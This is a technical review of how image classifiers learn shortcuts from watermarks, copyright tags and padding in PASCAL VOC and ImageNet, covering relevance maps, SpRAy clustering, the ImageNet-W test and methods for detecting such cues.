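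The role of pretraining is harder to judge because Bykov and colleagues do not state whether they started from weights learned on ImageNet. They say only that they changed the number of VGG-16's outputs from 1,000 to 20. If they did start from ImageNet weights, pretraining did not stop the network from using the tag. If they trained it from scratch, the result fits Lapuschkin and colleagues' explanation.

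However, ImageNet has its own watermarks. *Mark My Words* found sensitivity to Chinese watermarks in every ImageNet-trained network it examined, and warns that networks fine-tuned from them could inherit this sensitivity. Pretraining on ImageNet might therefore protect a network against one mark but make it sensitive to another.

The results for VGG-16 and the network of Bach and colleagues are consistent with an effect of VOC edition, but the two networks also differ in architecture, cropping and perhaps pretraining. Training one architecture four times, on each edition with and without ImageNet weights, would separate the effects of edition and pretraining. Testing all four versions on the same pictures without horses, with the tag added, would then show which had learned to associate the tag with horses.

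### How to design the tests

A removal test should change only the mark, which is difficult. Bach and colleagues explain in an appendix on checking their maps that a blurred patch can resemble sky, water or cloth, and so count as evidence for an aeroplane, a boat or a person. Random pixels create sharp edges, which a classifier based on brightness changes also detects. A white rectangle over the copyright tag would have the same flaw, since it replaces the edges of the letters with its own edges in the same corner.

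For their check, they replaced the local descriptors rather than editing pixels, drawing new ones from the Gaussian mixture that the classifier already uses. The replacements are therefore typical of ordinary photographs, but this works only for classifiers that use such descriptors. With a neural network, a practical alternative is to cover the tag by extending the grass or sand around it. Trying several fills is safer, because if the score drops by about the same amount with each, the fill is probably not the cause.

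A test on aeroplanes by Lapuschkin and colleagues shows how much the choice of fill can affect the result. Their network had learned to associate aeroplanes with the plain borders that appear when a photograph is padded into a square by repeating its edge pixels. They tried five other fills for the borders on all the aeroplane images in the test set, and each lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, while sky blue lowered it much less than random colours did. If they had tested only noise, they would have overestimated the importance of the original border, because noise also adds structure that lowers the aeroplane score.

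They then repeated the test on about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes. Padding the photographs with a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. No one has tested the horse tag this broadly, although the VOC 2007 test set has 4,678 photographs without a horse. In such a test, the inserted tag should match the originals in size, position and contrast, and the photographs should include streets and rooms as well as fields.

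*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also uses this design, with a clean set of test images, a copy of the same images with a watermark on each, and the two sets combined. Because every image appears both with and without the watermark, differences between photographs cannot explain a change in the predictions. The watermark consistently shifted the network's predictions towards the class "rook".

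Editing can also disturb a classifier in ways that have nothing to do with the mark, so the test needs a control patch. For a removal test, this means erasing an equally large area elsewhere, such as the bottom-right corner, using the same fill. The tag's own effect is then

effect = (score with the control patch erased) − (score with the tag erased)

Suppose a horse photograph scores 1.2 before editing, 1.0 without the control patch and −0.3 without the tag. Removing the tag lowers the score by 1.5, but removing the control patch also lowers it by 0.2, so the tag's effect is 1.3.

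The control for inserting the tag is to insert something else of the same size in the same corner. Comparing the tag with a different line of text shows whether the classifier has learned this particular tag or responds to any small print. Moving the tag to another corner tests whether its position matters, as it may for the Fisher vector classifier, which processes areas of the image separately.

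The removal test is less precise than the insertion test because it uses fewer images. If the classifier missed half of the roughly 55 tagged test horses after the tags were removed, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. For an insertion test on all 4,678 photographs without a horse, it would be at most 1.4 points. The removal test should include every tagged photograph, since choosing only those with the brightest corners would exaggerate the effect.

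Checking the images after they have been resized and cropped for the classifier is also useful. If resizing has made the tag illegible or cropping has cut it off, an unchanged score is not evidence that the classifier does not use the tag.

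## Searching a whole dataset for marks that nobody suspects

The tests on the horse tag began when someone noticed a bright corner on a relevance map. Searching a large dataset this way is slow, and a mark on a few dozen pictures of one class is easy to miss. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the relevance maps of a class into groups, so a person has to look at only a few from each group.

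### Grouping the maps of one class

SpRAy starts with a relevance map for every image of a class, such as the 274 horse photographs in the VOC test set. It divides each map into a 20 × 20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell, which gives 400 numbers per photograph, whatever the photograph's shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained very similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

SpRAy then finds each map's nearest neighbours, the maps whose 400 numbers differ least from its own. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about six for the horses. SpRAy links two maps if either is a nearest neighbour of the other.

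If the classifier uses very different strategies on different images, the linked maps should form separate clusters. SpRAy counts these clusters with a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

W has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair. D has the number of links of each map on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To see why this helps, give every map i a number x(i). Then

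xᵀLx = Σ (x(i) − x(j))²

where the sum runs over the linked pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of L is the lowest value this sum can take when the squares of the numbers x(i) add up to 1. The next eigenvalue is the lowest value for a second set of numbers at right angles to the first, and so on.

The sum is zero if every map has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If the maps form two clusters with no link between them, the sum is still zero when each cluster has its own number, so the second eigenvalue is zero too. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of completely separate clusters.

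Real clusters usually have some links between them. If six maps form two groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group and to none outside it, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one zero remains, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, known as an eigengap, still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of L that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

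A standard clustering algorithm then groups the maps, and t-SNE can plot them as points on a plane, with similar maps close together. Finally, a person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the highlighted feature belongs to the class.

### What the search found in PASCAL VOC

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the copyright tag in portrait photographs, and the tag in landscape photographs. The tag is one cue but forms two clusters, probably because SpRAy compares maps cell by cell and a photograph's format affects which cells the tag covers.

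The tag formed a separate cluster only in the maps of the classifier that relied on it. Clustering the photographs themselves produced a single large group, arranged by colour and composition, because the tag covers too few pixels to affect the comparison much. The neural network's horse maps also had no separate tag cluster.

But the researchers already knew about the tag, so this result only confirmed that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The aeroplane class was a harder test because a manual inspection of maps from all twenty classes had found nothing unusual about it. The neural network's aeroplane maps nevertheless had large eigengaps. In one small cluster, the relevance lay on the padding along the top and bottom edges. When the aeroplane is in flight, this padding is usually plain blue.

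The tests with other kinds of padding, described above, confirmed that the strips affected the score. Nobody could have found this cue by looking through the original photographs, because the padding is not in them. The outside-inside relevance ratio had not revealed it either, because the network mostly recognised aeroplanes by their bodies, which kept the ratio for that class low.

### Ranking the 1,000 classes of ImageNet

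A person can compare the eigenvalues of twenty classes, but a thousand take far longer, so Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, added a score that ranks classes for inspection. They computed maps of the ImageNet training images for VGG-16 at their full size of 224 × 224 pixels. They linked each map to its ten nearest neighbours, because using fewer broke the classes into too many fragments. The eigenvectors of the Laplacian then gave each map 32 coordinates, which place maps with many shared links close together.

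The score compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them:

separability = (squared distances of the cluster means from the overall mean) / (squared distances of the maps from their cluster means)

Both parts of the ratio are sums, measured along the direction in which the ratio is largest. Suppose one cluster has two maps at positions 0 and 2, and another has two at 9 and 11. The ratio is 40.5/4, or about 10. If the clusters overlap, with one cluster's maps at 0 and 6 and the other's at 5 and 11, the ratio is 12.5/36, or about 0.35. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, Anders and colleagues repeated the calculation for every number from 2 to 30 and averaged the results.

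In the garbage truck class, one cluster lay far from the rest. Its images all had the same yellow watermark in the bottom-left corner, and the relevance maps showed high relevance there. For cartons, the maps highlighted the Chinese characters in the centre and a smaller watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right. A cluster of mountain bike images had a grey border and a watermark. However, when Anders and colleagues later added the garbage truck watermark to other pictures, VGG-16's accuracy changed only slightly.

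A high score can also have a harmless cause. "Laptop" scored highest at 4.77, far ahead of the next class at 1.28, because it contains many computer renderings of a laptop in the same pose. Nearly identical pictures produce nearly identical maps, so they form a tight cluster whatever feature the classifier uses. Anders and colleagues suspect in their 2020 follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, that the rendering itself has become a shortcut, but the score alone could not show this. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third contained a likely shortcut, bare male torsos.

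They also checked the ranking by eye, looking for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class had such a feature. Among the random classes, the score was little better than chance at predicting one, and even some of the bottom 20 had suspicious features. The score therefore seems useful for choosing the first few classes to inspect, but it doesn't justify skipping the others.

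An experiment with handwritten digits shows that SpRAy can miss a shortcut. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit, each with about 20% of that digit's training examples coloured. They coloured every validation image and measured how often each network was wrong. SpRAy gave a clear signal for six of the ten digits. It gave almost none for 8, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

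### Searching inside the network

Comparing maps cell by cell works well for a mark that always sits in the same place, but less well for one whose position varies from image to image. Anders and colleagues also tried a distance measure that compares the shapes on two maps regardless of position and rotation. Another approach is to look at the activations, the values that neurons in a network pass to one another.

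Looking for images with unusual activations does not work well for finding shortcuts. In one experiment, Anders and colleagues used two copies of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one copy, they added a tiny grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplanes. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding the patch to a tenth of all images and labelling these as aeroplanes. They then ranked the images with an existing method for finding planted triggers.

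They scored the method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the patch above a random one without it. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor. For the patch on real aeroplanes, it was barely above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

SpRAy can also analyze the relevance of neurons in a middle layer, and the best layer depends on the cue. The laptop renderings and the mountain bikes' grey border separated best at the pixel level. The bare torsos, which vary much more in appearance, emerged a few layers deeper.

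#### Separate maps for separate features

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* divides one relevance map into several. Its method treats the activations at a middle layer as a point in a space with many dimensions, and splits this space into parts at right angles to one another. The relevance of part k is

R(k) = (U(k)ᵀa) · (U(k)ᵀc)

where a is the list of activations and c is each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. The matrix U(k) picks out the directions that belong to the part. An algorithm chooses the parts so that each has high relevance on some of the images and none dominates the rest. The relevances of all parts add up to the total for the layer, and LRP can trace each one back to the pixels separately.

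Splitting an explanation into parts, each with its own map, helps with semi-transparent marks, which a single map cannot separate from the object beneath them. With four parts for VGG-16, the maps for one part highlighted the Chinese characters on cartons when these were clearly visible, and the maps for the other parts did not. The relevance of this part distinguished images where the classifier used the watermark from those where it did not with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters.

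The difference is modest, and SpRAy might have done better with more than four clusters. The researchers knew about the watermark beforehand and picked the part that matched it. The experiment therefore tests how well the method isolates a known mark, which is easier than discovering one.

#### Components that a person can label

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes and had a person judge the results. They took the last layer before the output and multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight for the class. Principal component analysis then found the directions in which these products vary most among the training images of the class. Each component contributes a definite amount to the score:

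f = Σ α(l) + constant

where α(l) is the contribution of component l. A component with a high contribution on a group of pictures may correspond to the object, or to something that often appears with it. For "hummingbird", one component responded to a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, they generated a picture by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise α(l). They kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. Generating the pictures requires a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise.

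For each component, a machine learning researcher then looked at the generated picture, the five training images with the highest contribution, and maps of where the component responded. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something outside the class, all five images contained it, and the component responded mostly away from the class object. Each class took about 45 seconds, so all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

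Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings with photographs that showed the feature but not the object. Several other ImageNet classifiers also labelled pictures of empty bird feeders as hummingbirds. Such photographs are stronger evidence than a bright area on a map, because the object is absent and nobody has edited the picture. However, the total of 322 is probably too low, because a mark may fall outside the ten selected components or be missing from the five training images that the person sees.

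DORA, a method by Bykov and colleagues, looks for individual neurons that behave differently from the rest. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* notes that DORA uses synthetic images, so it does not need the original dataset. SemanticLens (2025) links neurons to descriptions in words, using a model trained on images and captions. A user can then search for neurons that respond to watermarks without knowing which class has them, but has to think of watermarks first.

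### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not suspect?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, doubt that such explanations can reveal a cue that nobody suspects. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, then trained networks on the images.

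In the insertion test, a network counted as relying on a cue only if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with the cue. In the normal networks used for comparison, each cue moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared the two kinds of network on images without the cue, because a user who does not know what to look for may see only such images. None of the methods they tested reliably distinguished the networks. On images with the cue, relevance maps highlighted visible cues such as the tag but were less effective for blur. Some maps also highlighted a cue when the network did not rely on it.

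Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped participants detect the shortcut unless they had been warned. Even then, the only type that helped was one that measures how strongly a class depends on a feature the user names, and it helped only with visible cues.

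*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. The paper proposes a way to compare different types of explanation for this task.

Clustering addresses part of the objection. To confirm a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise users to look at maps of images that contain the cue, computed for the class associated with it. Users who do not suspect the cue cannot select those images, but SpRAy includes them because it processes every image of the class. Researchers found the padding in aeroplane images and the mark in garbage truck images this way. Adebayo and colleagues' study tested four methods of producing relevance maps, but not LRP or clustering.

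The search can find a mark only if the searched images contain it, so searching the 50 validation cartons would miss the Chinese watermark, which appears only in the training set. The mark must also be common enough to form a cluster. If each map links to ten neighbours, a group of five marked images cannot form a separate cluster, because each must link to at least six images outside the group. Cues without a fixed place or shape, such as blur, are probably also harder to find.

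False alarms also remain a problem. If maps highlight a mark that the classifier ignores, SpRAy may group them into a convincing cluster. An insertion test can rule this out, and it becomes practical once the cluster shows which mark to test.

The study's result about people is harder to address, because someone still has to recognise that a cluster is suspicious. A mark that recurs across a row of maps should be easier to notice than one on a single map. But the people who found the padding and the garbage-truck mark were researchers looking for shortcuts, so they were more like the participants who received a warning. Repeating the user study with clusters instead of single maps would show whether people without a warning also notice the mark.

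## Testing the carton watermark across all ImageNet classes

Anders and colleagues reported the carton watermark in December 2019, before Li and colleagues presented it in December 2022 as a shortcut they had discovered. An appendix to the first version of Anders and colleagues' ImageNet search compares VGG-16 with VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. On carton photographs, the relevance maps of all three networks highlighted the central characters and the small orange mark in the corner.

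In their 2020 follow-up, Anders and colleagues also added the characters to every validation image in 100 ImageNet classes, which made VGG-16 less accurate. A copy they had trained with the characters on other classes did significantly better on the marked images. Anders and colleagues therefore deserve credit for the discovery. Li and colleagues do not cite their work and probably found the watermark independently. They contributed a standard test, with results for 32 models.

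Li and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have missed the watermark because it lies over the carton. Adding the watermark text to pictures of other objects separates its effect on the classifier from the carton's.

The web address or timestamp in the corner of many carton photographs matters much less than the characters in the centre, because the usual test procedure for most networks crops it out. The procedure scales a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph loses about 58 pixels on each side and 16 each at the top and bottom, which removes the corner text but leaves the characters in the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* therefore considers it unlikely that networks use the corner text to recognise cartons.

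The 2019 maps complicate this a little, since they did highlight the orange corner mark. Training crops vary in position, so a network has some chance to learn such a mark. But when Anders and colleagues added a small corner mark from the online marketplace Alibaba to validation images, it had only a weak effect. They point out that cropping probably removed the mark from most training images and that it appears in many classes besides cartons, which makes it a poor cue for any one class.

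### How ImageNet-W works

ImageNet-W is an insertion test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Li and colleagues overlay each image with the Chinese word for "shortcut", 捷径, repeated three times in a row. The characters are white, about half transparent and very thin. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, the font size is 36 and the line starts at the left edge, 40% of the way down. The six characters take up 216 pixels, so the text spans almost the full width of the image. A box around the text would cover about 15% of the image, but the strokes cover much less.

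The font grows in proportion for networks that take larger images. The software places the text relative to the image that the network receives, so cropping can't remove it.

Two differences in accuracy summarise the result:

IN-W Gap = (top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-W) − (top-1 accuracy on ImageNet)

Carton Gap = (carton accuracy on ImageNet-W) − (carton accuracy on ImageNet)

If a network has learned to associate the characters with "carton", the first number should be negative and the second positive. A network that ignores the text would score zero on both.

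Accuracy changes only when a model's top prediction changes, so Li and colleagues also measure smaller shifts. They average the probability each model assigns to "carton" over all validation images, then record how much this average rises when they add the watermark text. They do the same for the carton photographs alone. Without the text, the average over all images is between 0.05% and 0.10% for every model, about what one would expect for one of 1,000 classes whose probabilities add up to 1.

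### Results for networks trained on ImageNet

ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy falls from 76.1% on ImageNet to 49.4% on ImageNet-W, but its accuracy on cartons rises from 48% to 88% (from 24 to 44 of the 50 photographs). The mean probability of "carton" rises by 7.56 percentage points over all images and by 42.46 points on the carton photographs.

Li and colleagues also tested vision transformers, networks that divide an image into square patches and process each patch using information from all the others. The table shows some of the networks trained only on ImageNet, with the three changes given in percentage points.

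| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in mean carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 | +1.92 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | 74.6% | −20.7 | +44 | +2.94 |
| RegNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | +3.74 |
| Vision transformer B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| Vision transformer B/16 | 81.0% | −6.7 | +26 | +0.73 |
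| Vision transformer B/16, MoCo v3 | 76.6% | −16.0 | +22 | +1.97 |
| Vision transformer L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| Vision transformer H/14, MAE | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |

(B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. CutMix pastes pieces of one training photograph into another. MoCo v3 and MAE are ways to learn features from images before using the labels.)

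Li and colleagues report an average IN-W Gap of −10.7 and an average Carton Gap of +26.7 across all the models in their main comparison. These averages include models trained on much larger collections of web images, and those models tend to have smaller gaps. For the eleven models trained only on ImageNet, or on a restyled copy of it, the averages are −15.0 and +35.8.

A large gap on cartons does not always come with a large gap in overall accuracy. The B/32 transformer is almost exactly as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary images and gains nearly as much on cartons (17 photographs against 20), but it loses only a third as much accuracy overall. Both networks have learned to associate the text with cartons, but the transformer's association is seldom strong enough to override a clearly visible goldfish or hen.

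The networks also differ in how they were trained, which seems to matter at least as much as their architecture. Adding CutMix alone shrinks ResNet-50's IN-W Gap to −14.8. With MoCo v3, the B/16 transformer loses 16.0 points and ResNet-50 loses 20.7, a much smaller difference than between the ordinary versions.

Restyling the training images does not help much either. One ResNet-50 was trained on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a painting, which is meant to make networks rely more on shape. It has the largest Carton Gap of all, +52. Li and colleagues explain that the restyling often preserves the outlines of the watermark's characters or even makes them stand out more.

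Researchers still use ImageNet-W to test for shortcuts. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) used it in *Inhibited Self-Attention* to test a change to vision transformers. When an ordinary vision transformer processes an image patch, it gives every patch some positive weight, however unrelated. Their version subtracts a second set of weights that is largest for the least related patches, leaving many patches with a weight close to zero. They report that this reduces reliance on shortcuts in small transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet.

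#### How precise the carton figures are

Two of the transformers have Carton Gaps of +26 and +34, but that difference is only four of the 50 carton photographs, too few to rank them. Small changes in training can shift the gap by as much. When Li and colleagues retrained just the last layer of ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images, its Carton Gap was +30 instead of +40, although its overall accuracy and IN-W Gap barely changed.

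A network's starting accuracy also limits its Carton Gap. A network that already recognises 48% of the cartons can gain at most 52 points, while one that recognises 80% can gain at most 20. A network may therefore have a smaller gap because it recognised more cartons to begin with, not because it does not use the text.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a separate set of test images with ten photographs per class. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount as on the original validation images, with losses of 26.1 points for ResNet-50 and between 7.4 and 8.5 for the three ordinary transformers. With the watermark, ResNet-50 recognised seven more of the ten cartons, and the transformers three or four more. The effect is therefore not peculiar to the original images.

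### How much of the loss goes to "carton"

Li and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to models using the watermark as a cue for cartons. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because ResNet-50 loses 26.7 points of accuracy while its mean carton probability reaches only 7.63%.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A network can answer "carton" with a probability of 30% if all the other classes have less. But suppose that every lost image went to "carton". The average carton probability on those images could then be at most

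7.63 / 26.7 ≈ 29%

which is low for a winning answer. If the average were 60%, at most 12.7% of the images could have "carton" as their answer, and it would account for less than half of the loss. For the B/32 transformer, the same calculation gives an average of at most 15%, so an even larger share of its lost images probably goes to other classes. Counting the images whose answer changes to "carton" would settle the matter directly.

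The rest of the loss could have at least two causes. The characters hide part of the picture, which should make any object harder to recognise. They may also be evidence for other classes whose training photographs contain Chinese text.

The Carton Gap is better evidence for the shortcut. ResNet-50 recognises 20 more cartons when the text is added, whereas text that only interfered with classification would make cartons harder to recognise too. Li and colleagues show five photographs of cartons that the network mistook for a cradle, a paper towel, a printer, a wooden spoon and a modem. It classified all five correctly once the text was added.

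#### A test with real watermarks

*Disentangled Explanations* describes a smaller test on VGG-16 that used watermarks copied from three carton training photographs. The test covered cartons and the four classes VGG-16 most often confuses with them (crates, envelopes, packets and safes). The researchers added one of the watermarks, at half opacity, to a random quarter of the photographs of these four classes. Accuracy on the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%.

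The six-point drop understates the effect because only 50 of the 250 photographs had a watermark. The drop amounts to about 15 photographs, so the text caused wrong answers for roughly 30% of the watermarked ones.

The researchers then subtracted the part of the carton score that they attributed to the characters and left the other four scores unchanged. This recovered 3.6 points, which suggests that the network had labeled more than half of the lost photographs "carton". That share is higher than the probabilities for ImageNet-W imply, but the shortcut was much easier to trigger here because the network had only five possible answers and the objects already looked like cartons.

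### Script, wording or obstruction

An appendix by Li and colleagues helps to separate the possible causes. They replaced the text with six alternatives and tested ResNet-50 on each.

| Text | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Change in cartons recognised (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.64 | +40 | +20 |
| Chinese, the numerals one to six | −6.12 | +22 | +11 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.30 | +34 | +17 |
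| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 | +9 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 | +4 |
| Latin letters, a to l | −5.54 | +4 | +2 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 | +2 |

English and Arabic text give a rough idea of how much accuracy falls because text covers part of the picture. They lower accuracy by 5.5 to 7.8 points but hardly change the number of cartons that the network recognises. If the original Chinese text obstructed the picture to the same degree, about 20 points of the 26.6-point drop it causes would come from something else. The estimate is rough because the dense Chinese characters cover more of the picture than Latin letters do. English text may also push predictions towards classes such as book jackets, so obstruction may not explain its whole effect.

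The Chinese numerals and the English word both lower accuracy by a little over six points, but the numerals add 11 cartons and the English word only 4. The Japanese text adds 9, even though its IN-W Gap suggests that it obscures very little. ResNet-50's response to cartons therefore does not depend only on how much of the picture the text obscures.

Li and colleagues observe that the effect is stronger when the text looks more like the real watermarks, which have complex characters. The text does not have to be Chinese, because Korean has the second-largest effect on both measures. Like the original, the Korean text is a row of separate square blocks filled with strokes. The numerals are Chinese but much simpler, and "one", "two" and "three" consist only of horizontal lines. The meaning of the text does not explain the differences, since five of the seven texts mean "shortcut" and their effects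 on accuracy range from 2.66 to 26.64 points.

They conclude that the presence of a watermark matters and its content does not. This seems right for ResNet-50 if content refers to the meaning of the text, but it is too strong if content includes the shapes of the characters, because replacing one Chinese text with another cuts the loss of accuracy by three-quarters.

A cleaner control would be to cut the original characters into pieces and rearrange the strokes, which would keep the amount of ink the same. If adding the rearranged strokes to images didn't increase the number of carton predictions, ResNet-50 would have to be responding to the structure of the characters. Testing invented characters with the same density would then show whether the effect depends on real characters.

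Li and colleagues picked the first text partly because it had a larger effect than the others, so ResNet-50's drop of 26.7 points is closer to a worst case than to the typical effect of Chinese text on a photograph.

Wording could matter more for a classifier that has learned to link particular words with particular classes. *SwordBench* (2026) creates this situation by adapting the ImageNet-W overlay to print the name of the correct class on the training photographs and the name of another class, such as "church", on the test photographs. Accuracy drops significantly for some pairs of class and word.

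### Other classes that respond to Chinese text

ImageNet-W measures the effect on one class and on overall accuracy, so it can't show which other classes gain from the text. *Mark My Words* examines all 1,000 classes separately in 20 networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from the early AlexNet to vision transformers.

The researchers started with a collection of one photograph per ImageNet class and left out two that already had Chinese watermarks, leaving 998. They made four copies of each photograph and marked one with Chinese characters, one with Latin letters, one with Hindi characters and one with digits. Each mark consists of seven random symbols, drawn from the 20 most common in its script or from the ten digits, and is placed at a random position where it fits entirely within the picture. A classifier's response therefore cannot depend on one particular text or on a central position.

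For each class, the researchers compare the network's scores on the marked and unmarked pictures using the AUC, which here is the probability that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one. Suppose the "broom" scores are 1 and 4 on two unmarked pictures and 3 and 5 on two marked ones. The marked picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC below 0.5 means the mark tends to lower the score.

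Chinese characters produced much higher values than the other three kinds of symbol. Besides "carton", classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" responded strongly, though these objects have no natural connection with Chinese writing. For the other scripts, the most sensitive classes were those whose images normally include text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

The Hindi result adds to the comparison of scripts by Li and colleagues because Hindi characters are also fairly dense, but a horizontal line usually joins them into words. Their weaker effect fits the idea that networks respond to separate square blocks of strokes rather than to any dense writing.

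Some classes had unusually low values for Chinese text, meaning that their scores fell when the characters appeared. The study describes these as classes that detect the absence of a watermark. This could be a by-product of learning about cartons. Training on images of watermarked cartons raises the score for "carton" and lowers the scores of competing classes, and the network may learn to link part of that change to the text.

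The number of sensitive classes varied widely between networks. GoogLeNet had the most, 285 of 1,000. The study uses the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, so this count includes classes whose scores the Chinese text lowers as well as those whose scores it raises.

#### Sensitivity and reliance

A high AUC shows that a mark shifts a class's score by a lot relative to its variation between pictures. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the mark raises each by 2.3, the AUC is about 0.95. But almost none of the 998 pictures show a broom, so the "broom" score may be far below the highest score on nearly all of them. If the correct class leads "broom" by 10, raising the "broom" score by 2.3 doesn't change the prediction.

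A watermark can also cause errors while barely raising the AUC. Suppose it makes the classifier confidently label 5% of the pictures "broom" and has no effect on the rest. The AUC would be only about 0.53. Ranking the classes by AUC can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the number of errors the watermark causes.

Sensitivity also does not show that a network uses watermarks to recognise real brooms. The network may respond this way because many broom photographs in the training set have Chinese text, as the carton photographs do. *Disentangled Explanations* describes a sample of 100 carton training photographs, 42 of which had the watermark. Alternatively, brooms may share some internal features with cartons, so a neuron that responds to the characters affects both classes. To find out, researchers would need to count the marked broom photographs, then test the network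 on those photographs with the marks removed.

The study shows that adding Chinese text changes the scores of many classes in nearly every network tested. This may explain some of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-W that does not come from images being misclassified as "carton". Changing a correct prediction of "hen" to "apron" lowers accuracy as much as changing it to "carton", but it does not raise the mean carton probability.

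### What fine-tuned networks inherit

Many people take a network trained on ImageNet and replace its last layer, which predicts the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with one trained for their own task. They keep the rest of the network fixed, so the new layer uses features learned from ImageNet, including any that respond to watermarks.

*Mark My Words* tests this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 kinds of object. The researchers trained a new last layer, measured how strongly each new class responded to Chinese text, and found that some were highly sensitive. They then ranked the network's features by sensitivity to the text, left out the most sensitive ones and trained the layer again.

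Leaving out 0.5% of the features, or about 11 of the 2,208 that DenseNet-161 passes to its last layer, greatly reduced the response. Leaving out up to 10% did not noticeably lower accuracy on Caltech-256, so the new classifier evidently relied little on these features. This makes leaving them out a practical precaution for anyone who can add test watermarks to a few hundred pictures.

The experiment shows that sensitivity to Chinese text can carry over to a new task. This differs slightly from inheriting the carton shortcut, because the new layer lacks ImageNet's carton class and learns its own weights for each feature. If few Caltech photographs have Chinese watermarks, the weights on the features that respond to Chinese text reflect whatever else activates them, such as fine lines or lettering. The text could then push a picture towards almost any class. Users would see occasional strange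 errors on watermarked pictures, but no consistent wrong answer to alert them to the cause.

A network is also more likely to inherit the response when users keep most of its layers fixed. If they retrain every layer, the network can in principle unlearn the response, but this is unlikely unless the new training images contain Chinese text that would cause errors. According to *Mark My Words*, the earlier work on DORA had already found that the behaviour persists after fine-tuning on other datasets.

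The study reports sensitivity for the new classes but not how many predictions change. Someone who has fine-tuned a network can measure this by overlaying the ImageNet-W text on their own test images and comparing the predictions with and without it. Repeating the test with English text of similar size would show how much of the change is specific to the Chinese characters.

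## How marks enter web-scraped datasets, and how to count them

A mark can become a shortcut when one source supplies many of a dataset's pictures of one subject. Image owners tend to put the same mark on everything they publish, and many publish pictures of one kind of thing, so the mark appears mostly in one class.

Photographers specialise in this way. *Seeing Behind the Camera* (2015) trained classifiers to identify who had taken a photograph, then examined which of 54 broad object categories distinguished each photographer. The categories differed between photographers and did not depend entirely on their surroundings. One of the photographers, Brumfield, specialises in Russian architecture. If someone like him marked his pictures and a dataset used a few hundred of them for the class "church", that class would have its own mark.

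### How one archive could supply a fifth of the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the tags on the horse photographs as similar, so the photographs may have come from a single source, such as a horse-themed picture archive. The VOC 2007 organisers took all their photographs from Flickr, so if these came from such an archive, its owner or someone else must have uploaded them there.

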